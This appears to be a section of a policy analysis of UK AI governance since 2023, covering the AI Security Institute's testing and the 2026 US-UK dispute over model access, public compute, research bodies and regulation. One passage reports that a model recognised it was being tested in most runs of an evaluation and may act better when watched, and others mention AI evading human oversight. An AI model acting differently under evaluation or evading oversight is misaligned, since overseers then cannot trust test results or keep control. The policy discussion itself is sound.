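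AISI has also compared closed models, which stay under their developers' control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison gives ministers a rough idea of how long they have to prepare before a hacking ability first seen in a closed model becomes available to everyone.

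Results about a model's honesty or obedience are harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in normal use. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs in one AISI evaluation. Hacking tests have less of this problem, at least when a model succeeds, because it cannot break into a network without the ability to do so.

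### The 2026 dispute over access

AISI needs models before their release so that developers can fix the problems it finds in time. It also needs versions with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot get. For this access, Britain still relies on the voluntary pledges that Blair and Hague proposed as a first step. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). According to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator, Kyle said Labour would make the companies' commitments mandatory, but they remain voluntary.

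The arrangement worked well when a developer was willing. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's networks. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

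The American government then took more control over access to new models. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In September Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Two days later Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). An American official said the White House made the request because it wanted to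 secure American systems first and because "they're American companies".

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 by the first report, so the interruption probably lasted longer for that model.

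The American reasoning made some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is a weapon as well as a product, and a government might want to repair its own systems before an ally's testers receive the model. But the episode exposed a risk that Blair and Hague, who worried more about competition between companies, had largely overlooked. In September 2026 a company could have been willing to work with AISI and still have withheld its model to please its own government.

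A British legal duty could have helped in some ways. It would have given a company a good reason to refuse the White House's request or to seek an exemption. It would also have applied to the developers that failed to provide models in 2024, before Washington intervened. Parliament could have made testing a condition of offering a model to British customers.

A statutory power could not have guaranteed access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules, but notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. If Washington had issued an order instead of a request, an American company would have had to break one country's law, most likely Britain's. Such an order is plausible, since Bloomberg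 reported that the American government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Britain could then only have kept the model off its own market, which would have hurt British customers and had little effect elsewhere.

Access to models alone would also leave AISI far short of what Blair and Hague had in mind. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body's safety assessment differs from a company's. A law that only guaranteed AISI timely access to every model would not change that.

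To make AISI less dependent on early access to models, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British firms that check AI systems and to research ways of verifying what AI developers and agents do. This work would continue even if Washington cut off access again. But it could not replace early testing, because a method for checking models is of little use to a government that cannot obtain the dangerous ones.

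### A network of institutes instead of a coalition

Several countries acting together could threaten a developer with the loss of a much larger market than Britain's. Partly for this reason, Blair and Hague hoped other countries would join Sentinel, but those countries founded their own institutes instead. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link these institutes in an international network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, and note that Britain often helped to set them up.

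AISI also has partnerships with the Canadian and Australian institutes. AISI says that under the Australian agreement, made in May 2026, the two institutes work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings. Such agreements are much easier to reach than a treaty, because no country has to give another its money or authority. Separate institutes can also check one another's results. Several institutes already use Inspect, so AISI has some influence over how other countries test AI, though it has no power to instruct them.

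The network's weakness is that a developer loses nothing by refusing to cooperate. The United States helped to found it in 2024, but in 2026 the White House still tried to put American tests ahead of British ones. Neither AISI nor the network can compel a company to do anything, and Blair and Hague's five-year deadline for an international regulator is 18 months away, in mid-2028.

### The November 2026 letter and the new AI taskforce

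AISI's closest equivalent to the two-year warning of superintelligence expected from Sentinel is de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Burnham read two passages from it to MPs the next day, neither of which contains a date, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this speeds up development. They called it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

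Some coverage made the letter sound more definite than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed to AISI the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after finishing the quotation.

According to Faisal, the directors cited Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. They also cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. AISI can test a model that a company provides, but it has no right to inspect how the company uses AI internally. To assess the danger that most worried its directors, it therefore still relied on information from the firms that Sentinel was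 meant to check.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. His response did not include a slowdown of the kind Blair and Hague had wanted Sentinel to help coordinate. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt his principles as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency, and AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, but for now he has only asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which is a step towards the shared laboratory that Blair and Hague proposed,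 although Britain would keep control of the institute.

Burnham has his own taskforce, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which dates from 24 July 2026 and is separate from AISI and from the taskforce that Hogarth chaired. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, reports directly to Burnham. Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, but this time the purpose is to spread AI through public services and raise economic growth. Narayan leads the new Taskforce and is also the minister responsible for AISI, so one minister is in charge of both speeding up the use of AI and overseeing the body most likely to find reasons for caution. A new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham announced on 30 November and will chair, has the same two tasks.

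## Computing power, research bodies and regulation since the report

AISI needed computing power, and in 2023 Britain had little of it in public hands. The country had 1.3% of the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. The government's Future of Compute Review had proposed 3,000 accelerators for AI researchers and, by 2026, an exascale supercomputer, which does at least a billion billion calculations a second. Blair and Hague wanted 30,000 accelerators and exascale computing within a year, using rented machines if necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had used about ten times as many accelerators as the review proposed to train one model.

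### Public computing power against the 30,000 target

Governments have since built more than the review proposed but less than Blair and Hague wanted. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the first stage of the AI Research Resource cost £250 million and paid for two machines. Dawn, at Cambridge, came into use in early 2024, and Isambard-AI, at Bristol, opened fully in July 2025. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips (Today in the Markets' *UK pledges huge increase in computing capacity to build AI industry* gives about 5,000), and Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips.

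Counting chips understates the power of Isambard-AI and Dawn, because their chips are much faster than the Nvidia A100, which OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. An A100 does at most 312 trillion calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, compared with about 989 trillion for a chip in Isambard-AI and 839 trillion for one in Dawn. Dividing each chip's speed by 312 trillion and multiplying by the number of chips gives the number of A100s that each machine could replace in theory.

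| | Chips | A100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | about 17,300 |
| Dawn | 1,024 | about 2,750 |
| Total | 6,472 | about 20,000 |
| Share of 30,000 | 22% | 67% |

The second column may make the government's progress look better than Blair and Hague might have judged it. If ministers had ordered 30,000 accelerators in late 2023, they would probably have bought chips like Isambard-AI's, equivalent to about 95,000 A100s in total. But the table also leaves out a £36 million upgrade, announced in January 2026, that was meant to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful. A sixfold increase would raise the total to about 34,000 A100 equivalents. The true gain may be smaller, because makers often quote speeds for lower-precision arithmetic, which makes new chips look faster.

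Blair and Hague also predicted that in 2026 the whole British state would have only about as much computing power as OpenAI had needed for GPT-4. That was a good forecast. OpenAI reportedly used around 25,000 A100s, against Britain's 20,000 or so before the Cambridge upgrade. At a third of its top speed, which is typical of large training runs, Isambard-AI could repeat GPT-4's training in about four and a half months if nobody else used it. But Blair and Hague had expected most of the capacity to come from the exascale machine, which does not exist yet. Isambard-AI, which was not in the review's plans, made up the difference.

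By then GPT-4 was a modest standard of comparison. Training a model with as much computing as GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used would occupy Isambard-AI for more than 17 years, though few of its users want to train such a model. Salmon reports that an official evaluation by the consultants London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". In a survey, about two-fifths of users credited the machines with innovations or new products or services, but they had received their computing time free, so this is weak evidence of value for money. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

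Future demand is harder to estimate. A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that Britain needed 33 to 40 billion Nvidia H100 chip-hours a year for AI and would need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand for advanced computing. The two estimates cannot refer to the same demand, because Isambard-AI, running every hour of the year, supplies about 48 million chip-hours, less than 0.2% of 33 billion. The 15% figure probably reflects the survey behind it, which Technopolis acknowledged had reached too many people who already use national machines.

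The Starmer government planned a much larger expansion. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised over £1 billion to raise the AI Research Resource from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420 by 2030. AI exaFLOPS count low-precision calculations, so they are not comparable with the usual supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit arithmetic. On that test, Isambard-AI reaches only about a fifth of exascale.

### The Edinburgh exascale machine

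Sunak's government chose the University of Edinburgh as the site of the exascale machine in October 2023. Labour cancelled the project in August 2024, a month after taking office, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource. According to the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood, the project had been allocated £800 million, and the university had already spent £31 million on the building. Ministers blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments", and the two parties have argued since about whether the money was available.

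Some scientists saw a case for spending less on one giant machine. The physicist John Womersley told Times Higher Education that the cancellation would hold back cutting-edge research, but also that for every problem that needs an exascale computer, ten need a tenth of its power. His argument supports having several smaller machines, but not cancelling a large one without replacing it.

In June 2025 the government revived the project with up to £750 million, and a month later DSIT expected the machine to start operating in 2027. The hardware accounts for £300 million to £330 million of that funding (Cabinet Office, 2026). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body that will own the computer, exempted the contract from the normal procurement rules on 30 July 2026, citing national security.

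Builders broke ground that June. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, confirmed in *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) that the machine should reach exascale, about fifty times the power of its predecessor, ARCHER2. In its autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026) expected to name a supplier in early 2027 and to open the service in the first quarter of 2028. That is more than three and a half years after the date Blair and Hague wanted, and over a year later than the timetable they called too slow. The centre's director, Mark Parsons, saw one benefit in the delay, which has given scientists time to adapt their software to the new kind of chip. But he called it inexplicable that UKRI had decided to close ARCHER2 more than twelve months before its replacement arrives.

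### The Turing Institute, the AI Council and ARIA

Blair and Hague wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work, give the money to Sentinel and have the institute concentrate on digital twins, computer models of physical things such as bridges or engines. They thought lack of money was a poor excuse for its record, because the Canadian institute Mila and the volunteer group EleutherAI had done more with small budgets. The institute's director rejected the criticism, and Sunak's government let the AI work continue. In 2024 the institute secured a further £100 million of public money over five years.

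In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in the Labour government, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute to demand that the institute make defence and national security its main purpose. He also wanted new leadership and warned that the government might review the institute's funding. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that September. Kyle had given the AI Security Institute its security focus five months before his letter, so his demand fits his own priorities better than it fits the 2023 proposal. Blair and Hague had complained that the Turing Institute overlooked language models, and a move into defence does not in itself correct that.

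Blair and Hague wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised ministers since 2019, and listen more to leading technology companies. The council closed in 2023. That September, the Taskforce appointed its own advisers, including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian researcher who founded Mila. Ministers were replacing advisory bodies in several areas that year, so they may already have been planning to close the council when the report came out.

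Of the report's proposals, the one for ARIA most clearly fell short on funding. Blair and Hague wanted it to have at least £2 billion a year over the next Parliament. It started with £800 million for its first several years, and the 2025 Spending Review gave it a little over £1 billion for the following four, or roughly £250 million a year, about an eighth of what they asked for. Blair and Hague correctly predicted that ARIA's leaders would choose to work on AI without being told to. ARIA put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that looks for mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave. This research is closer to Sentinel's third objective than most of AISI's work is.

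The report's most expensive idea for universities was a set of "Disruptive Innovation Laboratories" combining AI with 15 other disciplines, each funded at the same level as its leading foreign competitors. In June 2026 ministers gave £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presents the money as an admission that Britain cannot match big technology companies' spending.

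### Reporting rules and American standards

Blair and Hague wanted Britain to broadly follow American regulatory standards in the near term and to establish its own regulator later, alongside Sentinel. They suggested the compute used to train GPT-4 as a possible threshold for their proposed duty to report large training runs. They also wanted cloud companies to check the identities of their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

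The United States acted on both ideas first. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and his officials drafted identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If Britain had copied American rules, as the report advised, it would have introduced a reporting duty and then had to decide whether to drop it once Trump revoked the order. The European Union, whose approach Blair and Hague wanted to avoid, now has a rule close to their proposal. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the computation used to train GPT-4.

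Compute thresholds also go out of date, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. A fixed threshold such as Biden's would therefore miss stronger models each year. A lower threshold would catch them, but also a growing number of weaker models as chips become cheaper. A threshold is still useful for deciding which companies to question, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

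Britain has neither rule. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would regulate large data centres for the first time, to protect them from attack and breakdown. It would not require their owners to find out who is training which AI models there.

### Labour's missing AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, contained a vaguer promise to seek suitable legislation. No bill followed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration, which at the time meant having no such law.

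Backbenchers have tried to go further. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government help. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

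Blair and Hague would have had some sympathy with both sides. They wanted ministers to discuss banning AI with certain abilities, such as copying itself without human help or deceiving people strategically. But they insisted that any ban be international, because the harm would cross borders. A ban only in Britain would stop Google DeepMind's staff in London from doing the work but still let the company do it in California. It would also need a legal definition of superintelligence that a court could apply to a system nobody has built. Sobel's supporters can answer that Britain would be more persuasive in asking other countries for a treaty if it had already accepted the terms.

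The government's plans are narrower. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, against AI. The changes could cover loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight, and the government will consider how to collect reports of serious incidents and near misses. Near-miss reports have made flying much safer because airlines can learn from a pilot's narrow escape before anyone dies. However, most early near misses with AI will happen inside developers' own laboratories, and a reporting duty that falls only on essential services would not reveal them.

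Internationally, British governments have had the most success with agreements that are not legally binding. Blair and Hague proposed starting with core principles that every country, including China, could accept without legal enforcement. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration of this kind. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" for the G20 would be another. Blair and Hague wanted a UN framework or treaty limited to the most urgent dangers to follow, but this has not happened. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can make rules. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Blair and Hague had hoped all nuclear powers would. Britain was not a party to that agreement.

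### The case for and against a binding law

Supporters of a law point first to the access dispute of 2026, when AISI temporarily lost early access to new models and had no legal means of regaining it. They also argue that a law would protect careful companies from careless competitors, since a developer that delays a release to fix a fault can lose customers to one that doesn't. And it could cover things that tests of finished models cannot show, above all how much of its own research a company has handed over to AI.

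Opponents of a law can point out that the voluntary system has produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and engineers tend to be more open with a tester who cannot fine them. Britain is also a small market, so a company might release its best models there late or not at all. A law could also lock in today's tests just as they stop working. This last objection follows from Blair and Hague's claim that regulation is a form of research, though they drew the opposite conclusion and wanted a regulator that could keep changing its methods.

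The objections are strongest against a law that would let officials block a model, and much weaker against a duty to disclose. A company can report a large training run, a serious incident or the share of its research done by AI without changing its product or delaying its release. Parliament could write those duties into law and leave the choice of tests to AISI. An American company could still refuse, but it would then be breaking the law by not filing a report, which is harder to defend than disputing whether its model is safe.

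### TBI's later position and the sovereignty debate

TBI's ambitions for British AI have narrowed since February 2023, when Blair and Hague called for sovereign general-purpose AI. In a September 2024 paper on Labour's promised bill, TBI favoured a law limited to the most advanced models over a general one. By 2026 it was arguing that Britain did not need its own ChatGPT, and that sovereignty meant having choices and bargaining power rather than owning every part of the technology. The change is partly due to cost. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing in a week in the third quarter of 2026.

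In the foreword to DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, described a choice between building British capability and remaining dependent on technologies "developed and controlled elsewhere". The plan combines over £1.1 billion of public and private money, but DSIT accepts that Britain will not reproduce the whole supply chain and concentrates on chip design, where the country is strong. A new £750 million supercomputer will include £400 million of specialised chips, with £150 million of that for novel designs that the government commits to buy in advance. Blair and Hague had proposed using supercomputer contracts in this way to support British industry.

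The plan came too late for Graphcore, a Bristol chip designer that the Japanese group SoftBank bought in 2024. "A New National Purpose" had thanked a Graphcore employee in 2023. SoftBank also owns most of Arm, which DSIT describes as Britain's most valuable company and whose shares trade in New York. An American firm, Playground Global, manages even the plan's new investment fund for hardware companies, which has up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank. Foreign owners can keep engineers in Cambridge and Bristol, but they have the final say on where to put the next factory or laboratory.

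Critics who fear that Britain is becoming only a customer for foreign AI therefore have a good deal of evidence. When work began at Edinburgh, Narayan promised researchers computing power "here in the UK, rather than relying on others". Public machines protect researchers from cloud companies that raise prices or close accounts, but Britain still depends on Nvidia, which makes the chips in Isambard-AI, and on the US government, which showed in 2026 that it could decide who receives the newest American models. If it withheld them again, British researchers could run open-weight models on their own supercomputers but would be several months behind, judging by AISI's cyber tests. AISI used two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for that comparison.
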